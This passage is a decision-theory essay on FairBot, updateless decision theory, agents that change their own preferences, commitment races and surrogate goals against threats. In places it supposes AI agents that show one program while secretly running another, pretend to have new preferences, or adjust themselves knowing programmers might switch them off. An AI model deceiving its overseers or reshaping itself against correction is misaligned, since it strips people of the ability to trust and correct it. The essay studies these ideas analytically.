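If the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too, so it never gets 0, the payoff for cooperating alone. A player who faces FairBot can get 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates with it. If her program defects, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects and she gets 1. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. A comment in the code makes no difference as long as cooperation can still be proved.

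The basic version of FairBot assumes unlimited time to look for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the argument to programs with limited computing power. Such programs can still fail to recognize a cooperative partner if the proof is too long for them to find.

The stronger assumption is that each program gets the other's complete source code, and that this code is what will actually run. Suppose a player could display FairBot and secretly run a program that always defects. She would get 5 if the other side didn't notice and 1 if it did, compared with 3 for running FairBot honestly. Like an agent that pretends to have new preferences, she would gain on average if the chance of detection were below 50%. She could also hide a mechanism that replaces FairBot after the other side has read it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion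 in Open-Source Game Theory* relaxes the assumption of full access by also considering partial transparency.

If the code shown is the code that will run, even an agent that follows causal decision theory has reason to submit FairBot, because its choice of program affects what the other program reads. The submitted program serves as a commitment, so the agent doesn't need FDT or a new utility function, but it must submit the program before the other side reads it.

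### Reading a utility function or a policy

An agent that wants others to treat it well can therefore show them what it wants (its utility function) or what it will do (its policy). Showing the utility function is usually better if others will meet the agent in many different situations. A full policy can be enormous, since 20 yes-or-no observations have more than a million combinations. A description of the utility function such as "counts a dollar of the programmers' losses as a dollar of its own" takes one line and gives some guidance in situations nobody anticipated.

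To predict an agent's behaviour from its utility function, a verifier also needs to know the agent's beliefs and decision theory, unless the preference is so strong that every decision theory leads to the same action. In the blackmail case, for example, an agent that hates paying enough will refuse under any decision theory.

A policy is easier to verify when only one decision matters and the program that makes it is short. Alice doesn't need to know everything the AGI values to find out whether she will get her $4. Even if an agent has no separate utility function to read, because its preferences are spread across thousands of small rules, it might still be possible to prove that these rules lead it to cooperate in one particular game. If the rules are too complicated for such a proof, a FairBot will defect against the agent even if the agent would have cooperated.

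Checking an agent's preferences has an advantage over checking its policy when the verifier cares about the distant future, because an agent normally tries to keep its preferences. A causal agent has no such reason to keep a policy. An FDT agent may keep one, but the verifier then has to check that the agent will keep using FDT.

Showing a policy instead of a whole utility function also lets an agent keep more information private. The buyer in Schelling's example would pay up to $20,000 for the house, and a seller who could read his whole utility function would know this. If he instead shows her a program that provably refuses any price above $16,000, she learns enough to make a sale, but not that he would have paid up to $4,000 more.

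## Which utility function governs after the change

An agent whose preferences have changed may still face bargains that served only its original preferences. Under UDT, it should follow the policy that was best by its prior beliefs, whatever it has observed since. But the best policy also depends on the utility function, and this agent has had two. Writers on UDT have usually assumed that the utility function stays fixed while the agent learns, so UDT doesn't specify which of the two to use.

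### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts it among the basic problems that motivate UDT. The paper uses stakes of $10 and $100, but the stakes here are larger to make the point clearer. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on tails, and gives it $10,000 if so. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

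Causal and evidential agents refuse, because they know that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring them nothing. A UDT agent compares the two policies by its prior:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: $0

So it pays. Paying is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, because an agent that leaves the $1,000 nearly always gets $1 million. Here, half the agents that follow the best policy lose $100 and get nothing, even though Omega never makes a mistake.

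How much evidence an agent should ignore depends on what the predictor takes into account. Demski and colleagues imagine that the coin's bias is unknown and that Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and, at the stakes above, refuse to pay only if it thinks the chance of tails was more than about 99%. But if Omega bases the reward on how often the agent would pay across all the sequences of practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay as if the coin were fair.

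In a sense, any agent that updates on the toss has changed what it cares about. Once it knows the coin landed tails, it ranks its options exactly as it would if it had kept its prior and become indifferent to everything that happens on heads. UDT rules out that change, but it is less clear how a UDT agent should treat a change in preferences unrelated to the coin.

### A change of values after the toss

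Suppose the agent gives all its money to an opera house. If the coin lands heads, Omega pays the $10,000 at once, and the agent gives it to the opera that evening. If it lands tails, Omega waits a week before asking for the $100. However the coin lands, the agent loses interest in opera during that week and comes to care only about a hospital. The $100 would come out of the hospital's money, while the $10,000 would have gone to the opera.

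| Judged by | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Original function and prior beliefs | $5,000 | $0 |
| New function and prior beliefs | −$50 | $0 |
| New function, knowing the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Paying is now worth $50 more than before under the original utility function, because the opera no longer bears any of the cost, but under the new function paying is a loss even if the agent ignores the result of the toss. An agent that sets aside only its knowledge of the result will therefore refuse. It will pay only if it also sets aside its new values.

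The conflict arises because the agent's values change after it would have received the benefit but before it has to pay the cost. If Omega also waited a week to pay out on heads, the hospital would get the $10,000, and paying would be worth $4,950 by the new utility function.

The case is hard only if Omega predicts what the agent would do after its values change. If Omega instead considered only what the agent would have done with its values unchanged, a policy of paying only while the agent still loved opera would win the opera $10,000 on heads and cost nothing on tails. The agent would then have no reason, under its original utility function, to want its changed self to pay.

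### Keeping the original function in charge

One answer is that the original function still governs. This answer fits easily into UDT's formula, since "I now care only about the hospital" can be one of the observations a policy covers. The agent uses its original function and its prior to pick the best policy, and so it pays. On this view, the new function is a kind of malfunction, and a good decision theory should protect the agent's original aims from it, just as it protects them from inconvenient news.

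But if the original function governs every choice, the agent will go on giving all its money to the opera, however warmly it may feel about the hospital. The patron with the scanner would be right not to pay such an agent for loving her lighthouse, because its new utility function doesn't control its behaviour. To earn her million, the agent would have to replace its whole way of choosing, including its habit of consulting the original function.

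A narrower version uses the original utility function only for bargains that began before the change, and the new one for everything else. The hospital then gets all the agent's money except the $100 that goes to Omega. This version needs a limit on what counts as a bargain. Otherwise, supporting the opera forever could count as one, since the agent would have liked that policy when it loved opera. A natural limit is to count only cases where someone else based their treatment of the agent on a forecast of what it would later do.

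The agent may also have had more than two utility functions, in which case it has to decide how far back to go. If it returns to a state of knowledge in which it doesn't know who or where it is, it is unclear how it could know what it wants. One suggestion is that it should also return to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how its values ought to develop, and use them to choose both a policy and a method for forming new values. Those earlier preferences might then require the agent to change its utility function. This is perhaps no stranger than requiring it to hand over $100 for nothing, and the agent's present values also came from some process.

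A critic can reply that this only changes what the agent holds fixed. If the agent chooses a method for forming values at the start and always follows it, its later values are just more observations, and its earliest preferences still decide everything. The suggestion works better for an agent whose later values are discoveries about what it wanted all along than for one whose tastes drift.

### Letting old bargains lapse

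Another answer is that the new function governs and the agent owes nothing to the old one. People debated a similar case in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). Matolcsi wants humanity to promise that, if it survives the arrival of powerful AI, it will spend some of its resources on the goals of AIs that would have spared humans had they taken over. He fears that he would no longer want to keep the promise once the danger had passed and he had come to judge everything by its total benefit. One commenter advised him to commit only to thinking it over carefully later. Matolcsi, who described the commitment he wanted as his current self yelling at his future self, worried that a future self with nothing at stake would reason its way out of the promise.

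Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asked why such yelling would have any effect. A child might vow to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, and the adult he becomes would ignore it. Another commenter had known a few adults who made commitments of this kind, but wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through. Matolcsi answered that the adult probably would honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Dai doubted that this carries over to future people. He argued that people now have little use for the last few dollars of a fortune, but future people who spent everything directly on what they valued would feel the loss of even a small share.

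Anthony DiGiovanni then asked Dai why, in that case, he expected his future self to follow UDT when that self would no longer benefit from doing so. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorses UDT. He still thinks it is better than any other specific theory he knows, but it has many open problems. He said that if his future self follows something like it, he will do so because he thinks it is right at that time, not because he once committed to it.

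Dai still found it odd that an earlier self, which knows less, would want to overrule a later self that shares its values. He said this would make more sense if the agent's values kept changing so that it cared only about the worlds it might still be in. DiGiovanni thought the two selves' different incentives were enough to explain this. Before the driver rescues him, the man in the desert is better off being someone who would pay, but once he reaches the cash machine, he is better off not paying.

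The opera lover fits Dai's description, since the two selves have different values. That explains why the earlier self would want to bind the later one, but it gives the later self no reason to comply. Dai's own reason for following UDT is that it seems right at the time, which will motivate the changed agent only if its new values include keeping such bargains.

A designer might want an agent to stop pursuing its old aims after the change. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that maximises one utility function before a transition and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the transition. Such an agent would let its makers update its values. If asked for $100 after the change, it would refuse, because it would then be maximising only the second function.

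The refusal harms the original aims, because Omega foresees it and the opera therefore gets nothing if the coin lands heads. An ordinary agent that expected its values to change would pay up to $5,000 before the toss to bind its later self, and would have another reason to prevent the change.

### Bargaining between selves

The agent might instead look for terms that both selves could accept. Demski and colleagues note that UDT already resembles utilitarianism among an agent's possible selves, since it takes $10 from one to give $100 to another. This trade is simple when all the selves want the same thing, but in the opera case one self gives up something it values for a gain it doesn't value.

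A payment can fix this if somebody enforces it. Suppose that before the toss the agent puts $150 of the opera's money into an account. If the coin lands heads, the money goes back to the opera. If it lands tails, the account pays the hospital $150 once Omega has received its $100. The changed agent then gains $50 for the hospital by paying, so it pays even if it follows CDT. By the original utility function, the arrangement is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $150, or $4,925. It works like Schelling's bet, but with a reward instead of a penalty.

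Without the account, the earlier self could only leave the $150 to the later self and hope that it paid Omega. The later self would take the money and refuse to pay, unless it already had a reason to keep agreements with a self that no longer exists. Bargaining can set the terms of an agreement between the two selves, but it doesn't give the later self a reason to keep it.

Bargaining might also limit what one self can ask of another. Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, welcomes a proposal by Demski to treat UDT as a bargain between the branches of a coin toss. Demski suggests that an agent in one branch may be willing to give up $100 so that its counterpart in another can have $10,000, but need not agree to do so any number of times. He finds repeated muggings less tempting when they all depend on one coin. With 100 muggings on a single toss, the agent in the tails branch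 loses $10,000 and gains nothing. With 100 separate tosses, the agent wins about half of them in nearly every branch and ends up hundreds of thousands of dollars ahead. Both series have an expected value of $495,000, so an agent that only adds up expected dollars is indifferent between them.

An updateless agent that reasons from an early enough point of view may end up bargaining with agents who never shared its values. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and one where paperclips are. One agent wants only lollipops, another wants only paperclips, and each has enough material for ten of the easy product or one of the hard one. If each keeps its own material, the paperclip agent expects 5.5 paperclips. If both agree in advance to give everything to whichever agent wants the easy product, the paperclip agent expects ten. Under UDT, it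 therefore hands over its material in the lollipop world and makes no paperclips.

Both agents gain from this deal because each knows what it wants before it knows which world it is in. If an agent reasons from a point so early that it doesn't know which product it will want, it has to decide how many lollipops are worth a paperclip, and there is no standard way to compare the two utility functions.

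### Choosing for changing selves

The same question arises in ordinary life. In their survey, Strohmaier and Messerli discuss L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which teach a person what something is like and also change her deepest preferences. Someone who puts her career above family may put family first once she has a child. In deciding whether to have one, she has to settle which of these preferences should guide her, and she may not know what her later preferences will be.

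Paul thinks that imagination, other people's reports and statistics can't tell her what being a parent would be like for her. This uncertainty matters less to an agent that judges a change by its original utility function. A man considering whether to make himself hate blackmailers needs to forecast whether he would then pay them, and he can do that without knowing how the hatred would feel. The uncertainty matters more if he cares about his own future happiness. It also matters to a UDT agent whose policy is meant to cover every set of values it might come to have, since it can't plan for values it can't conceive of.

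Critics of Paul reply that people can learn a lot about an experience they haven't had. Strohmaier and Messerli report a study by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for others. People might, however, be worse at predicting what they will want than how happy they will be.

Paul proposes choosing according to how much one wants to discover a new experience and a new self. Strohmaier and Messerli think this conflicts with her demand that such choices be authentic, because she thinks authenticity requires imagining what the outcomes would be like. The proposal also applies only before the change, so it doesn't cover the former opera lover, who has already discovered his new self and still has to decide about the $100.

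If a person could foresee her new preferences, Strohmaier and Messerli note, she would still have to choose between her current preferences, her later ones, perhaps her past ones, and some combination of them. They cite Richard Pettigrew among the philosophers who have examined this choice. Pettigrew favours giving weight to past and future selves as well as the present one. Suppose the agent gives its original function a weight of w and its new one a weight of 1 − w, and counts a dollar for the opera as equal to a dollar for the hospital. By its prior beliefs, paying Omega is better if

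w × $5,000 > (1 − w) × $50

which holds if w is more than about 1%. Even a slight regard for its past self would be enough. But if it uses what it knows about the coin, paying gains the opera nothing and costs the hospital $100, so it refuses at any weight below 100%. Regard for a past self secures the bargain only in an agent that is also updateless about the toss.

The 1% threshold assumes that a dollar for the hospital counts the same as a dollar for the opera. If the agent counted a dollar for the hospital as equal to a thousand for the opera, its original function would need a weight of more than about 91%. Neither utility function contains an exchange rate with the other, so the agent has to get one from somewhere else.

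The weights might depend on the kind of change. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn asks whether a change of taste puts a person in a better position to judge, a worse one, or one that can't be compared with the old. If the agent came to prefer the hospital after learning how patients suffer, there is a case for letting the new function govern. If someone drugged it, the case for the old function is stronger. If its tastes merely drifted, neither function is favoured, and a compromise looks most reasonable. The agent still needs a standard for telling these cases apart, and that standard may also depend on which function it uses, since its original self might consider any loss of interest in opera a kind of damage.

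### Would an agent choose a successor like itself?

A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it and can redesign its later self has no reason to give that self a different theory. CDT is not reflectively stable in Newcomb's problem. Demski and colleagues study this property under the name "tiling". They say that one stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer to modify the later one.

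In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to certain observations in a certain way. For every such action, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron instead of actually doing it. Therefore, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behavior without it.

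The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues concerns UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. A self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as a policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that works out its entire policy in one calculation has no later decisions left to trust, and no realistic agent could do that calculation.

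UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, chooses one action at a time, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to its other choice being green, it expects 10g dollars from pressing green and 5(1 − g) from pressing red, so it presses red if g is below a third. Such an agent would have reason to modify itself to use UDT 1.1.

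Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 has no reason to modify itself if problems like this don't arise. They admit that simply assuming no such problems arise comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. In a further theorem, the agent instead reasons about its own decision procedure, knowing that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0 but not what they will be. This theorem needs more assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications, and the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows which choice that is. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. They present all these results as preliminary sketches.

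All of the theorems assume that the agent keeps the same prior and utility function throughout, and that a modification changes only what it does. The theorem about UDT 1.1 therefore supports the argument that a policy can replace a change of preferences, but both apply only when expected utility depends solely on outward behaviour. The patron's scanner would break this condition because it would tell the real soldering from the pretence.

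The theorems also don't determine whether an agent should value the opera or the hospital. If an agent that values the opera meets the assumptions, it has no reason to modify itself. If something outside its control then makes it value the hospital, the same theorem can apply to the new function, and the agent has no reason to change back. An agent that planned to follow one function this week and another the next would usually have a reason to modify itself, because this week it would want to change next week's function. Armstrong's agent avoids this only because it is designed to be indifferent to whether the transition happens.

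Reflective stability may not be desirable. In his exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai considers building UDT into AI systems, which would then use it until they decided to stop. If UDT is reflectively stable, they would never stop. Dai objects to this even more strongly than to committing himself to UDT, which makes sense for someone who expects that a better theory may turn up.

### Loyalty to a past self

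Some objections to UDT target its claim that paying Omega is rational. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied tries to keep the behaviour without claiming that it is rational. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of the work on UDT first appeared.) He starts from the agreed point that it would be good to have committed in advance not to pay a blackmailer. He then proposes a single "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would still study which acts are rational, and commitment theory would study how to "force our future selves to be irrational".

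Schmied describes the great commitment as a psychological change, a new sense of acting correctly that amounts to cooperating with one's past self. He says that it gives the same practical advice as FDT. In his version of MacAskill's bomb case, a man sees the bomb and reaches for the safe box, but finds that he can't take it because he would hate himself for betraying his past self. He takes the bomb and burns to death.

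On that description, the commitment looks a lot like a change of preferences. The man now values loyalty to his past self more than his life, much as Schwarz's proud agent values its pride more than the money it loses. Commitment theory would then produce the behaviour that FDT recommends by changing what the agent wants, so it would not be an alternative to changing preferences.

Loyalty to its past self could still help the agent in the opera and hospital case. If its new utility function includes a dislike of breaking faith with its past self worth more than $100, it will pay Omega. But the change that replaced opera with the hospital might also have removed the loyalty. An agent designing its own successor can write the loyalty in, but one whose values merely drift can't be sure it will survive. The strength of the loyalty also matters. A weakly loyal adult would honour Matolcsi's tiny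 share for action figures, while an adult with unlimited loyalty would spend their whole income on comic books.

A commenter on Schmied's essay objects that the great commitment would make people updateless only about what they learn after making it. It would not cover predictions that others had already made, and neither would a causal agent's rewriting of itself. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. That is plausible for people, but less so for a program whose old source code someone else has.

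The philosopher Kenny Easwaran welcomes the separation of the two questions. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the best procedure for making decisions doesn't always produce the rational act, just as the best moral rules may sometimes require an act that does less good than another. Schmied disagrees with this defence of his own proposal. He thinks followers of FDT and UDT are right to call the act itself correct but haven't properly explained why, and that explaining it requires claims about what is real. He offers commitment theory as a starting point for discussion with sceptics.

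On LessWrong, a commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei thinks this concedes too much. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational than settle for a plan to make their later selves irrational. Schmied answers that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with acts and one with commitments. This doesn't settle what the former opera lover should do, because keeping the $100 would be rational as an act and paying it would be rational as a commitment.

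Another reader asks how far back loyalty should reach. People believe their values are widely shared partly because of what they have observed. If they set aside everything, including those observations, they might have to give more weight to values that aren't theirs. Schmied replies that this is oddly selective, since someone who set aside everything would no longer know what sort of universe he was in, or whether it contained anyone else to share his values.

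A reader of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* asks whether he has just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever somebody offers to split $10 with him. He supposes it would have been good to be known for that, but it would have been good only if the person making the offer had not already committed to giving away no more than $1.

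## Threats and bargaining among agents that can change their preferences

A blackmailer who only predicts and responds will leave an agent alone if it visibly hates paying. But the blackmailer may be able to commit herself or rewrite her own utility function too. Each side then has equal reason to make the other adapt.

### A game of chicken

In a game of chicken, each side does best by insisting while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Suppose agents A and B have a dispute with these payoffs in dollars, A's first:

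| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A insists | 80, 20 | −100, −100 |

A does best to yield if B is sure to insist and to insist if B is sure to yield. When neither knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each insists 20% of the time. Insisting and yielding are then each worth $44 on average, and the agents fight in 4% of their meetings.

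Now suppose A comes to dislike yielding as much as losing k dollars, and B can see this. If B insists, yielding is worth 20 − k to A and fighting is worth −100, so A will fight if k is more than 120. In that case B yields, and A gets $80, which is $36 more than before by its original utility function.

B can make the same change. If both do so before either learns about the other, they fight and lose $100 each. Learning just before the fight that the other has also changed wouldn't prevent it. With a penalty of $130, for example, yielding is worth −$110 to each agent, so each still prefers to fight.

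The choice of whether to change is therefore another game of chicken:

| | B keeps its preferences | B changes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its preferences | 44, 44 | 20, 80 |
| A changes | 80, 20 | −100, −100 |

If B changes its preferences with probability p, changing is worth 80 − 180p to A and keeping its current preferences is worth 44 − 24p. Changing is better for A only if p is below about 23%.

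An agent with a policy of always insisting gets the same payoffs as one that hates yielding, so FDT doesn't remove the problem. Exact copies that follow FDT will both yield, just as twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that reason differently might not.

One reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay Soto published in February 2024, describes the difficulty as a regress. If my opponent would yield to a machine that always insists, I should turn myself into that machine. But my opponent can reason the same way about me, so I shouldn't be someone who yields to such machines. If I never yield to them, though, I have become one myself, and two such machines produce the worst outcome.

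### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) discusses this difficulty in *The "Commitment Races" problem* for agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care whether its present options result from someone's earlier bad behaviour. If B has already bound itself to insist, A yields, because $20 is better than −$100. Each agent therefore has reason to commit first.

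The outcome of this race depends on who knows about whose commitment. If A learns that B has committed to insisting and then decides what to do, B has won, even if the two agents have never met. Thinking about B can put A at a disadvantage, because A may discover a commitment it would rather not have responded to. Both agents are therefore under pressure to commit while they know little about each other, which is when their commitments are most likely to clash. For example, two agents might each resolve never to accept an unfair division of $100. If one thinks equal shares are fair and the other thinks its larger contribution entitles it to $60, they will get nothing.

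An agent can discourage others from committing to insist without always fighting those who do. Suppose two agents, A and B, would otherwise both yield and get $50 each, but B considers committing to insist. B would then get $80 if A yields and lose $100 if A fights. If A yields with probability y, B expects 80y − 100(1 − y), which is less than $50 when y is below five sixths. So if A fights slightly more than one time in six, B has no reason to commit. If B commits anyway, A gets about $0 on average instead of the $20 it would get by always yielding. This policy works only if B knows about it before committing and expects to get $50 by not committing. If B believes it deserves $80, it may respond to A's resistance with a stronger commitment.

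### Does updateless reasoning end the race?

In chicken, an updateless agent's prior includes beliefs about the other side. Suppose A thinks that B is an adapter with probability a, and has otherwise committed to insisting. An adapter finds out A's policy and chooses the best response to it. A compares two policies:

- Always insist: 80a − 100(1 − a)
- Yield to anyone who has committed to insisting: 20

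The second policy gets only $20 even from an adapter, because an adapter that knows about the policy will commit to insisting. Always insisting is better if a is above two thirds.

An updateless agent that is 70% confident of meeting an adapter therefore insists, with an expected payoff of $26. If it meets another agent with the same prior, they fight and lose $100 each. Each will insist even if it learns of the other's commitment beforehand, because its policy already covers that observation. At 60% confidence, always insisting would have an expected payoff of only $8, and the agent would choose the policy of yielding. UDT specifies how both agents should act on their priors but not which priors they should have, so the race is now over which prior to have.

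Yudkowsky objected to Soto's essay, arguing that updateless agents have no reason to fear information because they can react to it as their past selves would have wanted. The exception would be an agent that somebody punishes for having learned something, and the punisher would lose by doing this.

Soto agreed, and said that he had caricatured updateless agents by describing them as scared to learn. But an updateless agent still has to decide, based on its prior, how far its actions should depend on what it learns. If the agent responds to the other side's commitment, it avoids fights but others can exploit it. If it ignores the commitment, it can't be exploited in this way but may end up in a fight. Soto argues that no rule can settle this for every possible prior, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

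Soto also doubts that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid the problem. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it gets easier for it to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. This doesn't show that they will fail. He allows that their ability to cooperate might grow faster, but he considers that an additional assumption.

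Another reader suggests that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. An agent would then never lose by thinking clearly, though it would do worse in some unusual problems. Soto replies that this protects agents only if others also give up the advantage of committing before they think. Whether others will do so depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

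*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent agent could escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument on 16 April 2025, and now defends the weaker claim that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. In the dispute over $100, for example, one agent might demand $55 and the other $50.

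### Threats that demand new preferences

A threatener may demand that an agent change its preferences rather than hand over money. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the paperclip AGI fears that somebody could force it to adopt a worse utility function by threatening to kill many people or destroy many paperclips. It therefore makes itself hate giving in to blackmail.

An agent that has already changed its preferences once can be especially vulnerable. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between an AGI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To make the alliance binding, each comes to give half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a third AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. Suppose these are the results, in tons:

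| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the shared function | Value by the paperclip AGI's original function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Give in | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

Both allies give in, because their shared utility function assigns the result a value of 500. The AGI that started out wanting paperclips now wants to get rid of them. It agreed to each change, and each was an improvement according to the utility function it had at the time.

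Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI could have prevented this when it joined the alliance, by also making itself hate any later change that was worse by its original function. It would then have refused the third AGI's demand, even if this meant war. Its ally needs similar protection, because a thumbtack maximiser won't trust a partner whose new fondness for thumbtacks could easily disappear with the next change. The two might agree to change again only in ways that are better by both original functions, though this would also rule out some changes that would help one of them.

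Being able to change one's preferences creates something for a threatener to demand. Suppose a threatener would gain $300,000 if an agent came to share her aims, and carrying out her threat would cost her $50,000. If the agent gives in with probability q, making the threat is worthwhile when

$300,000 × q > $50,000 × (1 − q)

which holds if q is more than one in seven. An agent that obviously can't change its preferences is safe from this demand, although she might ask it for money instead. A demand for new preferences can also do more lasting harm. Someone who pays a blackmailer $1,000 still wants to keep the rest of his money, but an agent that has adopted a threatener's aims will go on serving them willingly.

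A policy of refusal works well against a threatener who makes threats only when she expects them to succeed. The policy has to cover demands to abandon it, or she could start with that demand. It also has to distinguish threats from other reasons to change. The programmers who considered switching off the paperclip AGI were afraid of it and would probably have done so whether or not it could respond. If it had refused on principle to change under pressure, it could have expected to make far fewer paperclips.

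Refusal works less well if the threatener has also modified itself. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI could become a better blackmailer by publicly modifying itself so that others believed it would carry out its threats. If its target had modified itself never to give in, the two would be in the same position as the agents in chicken that both hate yielding.

A threat can work even when the target hardly believes it. In Pascal's mugging, a mugger threatens an enormous loss that he almost certainly can't inflict. Suppose he threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips and the AGI thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance that he could do it. The expected loss is 1,000 paperclips, so the AGI would do better to give him 999. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI could protect itself by publicly changing its utility function to value revenge on muggers or to stop caring about the kind of improbable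 disaster they threaten. Ceasing to care about improbable disasters is risky, though, because some of them are real. A policy of refusing people who make such threats would still let the AGI guard against other unlikely disasters, such as asteroid strikes.

### Surrogate goals

An agent could make it harmless for others to carry out threats, instead of trying to prevent them. A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

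In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. She therefore comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, nothing happens that is bad by her original utility function.

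Suppose that Alice would lose 10 units of utility if Bob carried out his original threat, and that he does so one time in ten. The damage costs her 1 unit on average. If he threatens the sphere instead, it costs her nothing by her original function. She still loses whatever she gives him. If she gives in the other nine times and loses 2 units each time, her average loss per threat is:

| | From giving in | From threats carried out | Total by her original function |
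|---|---|---|---|
| Without the surrogate goal | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| With the surrogate goal | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Under her new utility function, she loses 2.8 units in both cases. She has to feel this loss to respond to threats against the sphere as she would have responded to threats against her life.

Baumann sets several conditions for the idea to work. The goal must concern something that hardly ever occurs unless someone is making a threat, so that Alice doesn't spend her time hunting for platinum spheres. She could also arrange to care about the sphere only when somebody threatens to make one, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

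The surrogate goal must also be separate from her original goals. If she adopted the goal of preventing murder, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Even if the goals are separate, he might combine two threats to put more pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests that she treat larger spheres as worse, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one.

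Bob has to believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before, though Baumann says this leaves her no worse off, since she still cares about her life too. But once she cares about the sphere, she has a reason to keep this secret, because telling Bob would invite threats against it, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it.

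The hardest condition to meet is that the change should leave threats exactly as attractive to Bob as before. If threats become less attractive, he may punish Alice for considering the change by attacking her original goals. If they become more attractive, she will face more of them. With the figures above, the surrogate goal stops being worthwhile once it makes threats about 56% more frequent, since 1.56 × 1.8 is about 2.8.

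Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, explains that this condition is hard to meet when threateners know things that their target doesn't, such as what each threat would cost them to carry out. Suppose the original threat would cost one threatener $100 to carry out and another $60. If making the sphere would cost either of them $80, only the first will switch to it. A sphere that costs $50 will attract both, but it also makes threats cheaper for both. If Alice doesn't know their costs, she can't choose a separate surrogate for each.

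Several targets may also need to coordinate. Baumann notes that a threat to Alice's life affects her relatives too. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob can pressure the whole family at once only by returning to the original threat. If strangers with different aims all adopt the same surrogate goal, each may have to respond to threats meant for someone else.

### A surrogate policy

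Baumann thinks that a UDT agent could get the benefit of a surrogate goal without changing its preferences. It would adopt a policy of treating threats to make the sphere as seriously as threats to its life. The agent does not care whether the sphere exists, but it would sometimes pay Bob not to make it, because if it refused every such threat, Bob would threaten its life instead. A causal agent with its original preferences would refuse to pay once Bob had threatened to make the sphere, so it would need to change its preferences or bind itself in advance.

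Yudkowsky had rejected the idea because the new utility function would be unstable. An agent that truly cares about the sphere has a reason to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect it, or to stop caring about the sphere so that nobody threatens it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its new utility function. He isn't sure this is satisfactory, but he doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. A UDT agent with its original utility function avoids the problem.

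A UDT agent would adopt the surrogate policy only if it were the best one available. If Bob would not threaten an agent that always refused, the agent would lose nothing by refusing, which is better than losing 1.8 units. The surrogate policy is more useful against threateners who make mistakes or have committed to carrying out their threats.

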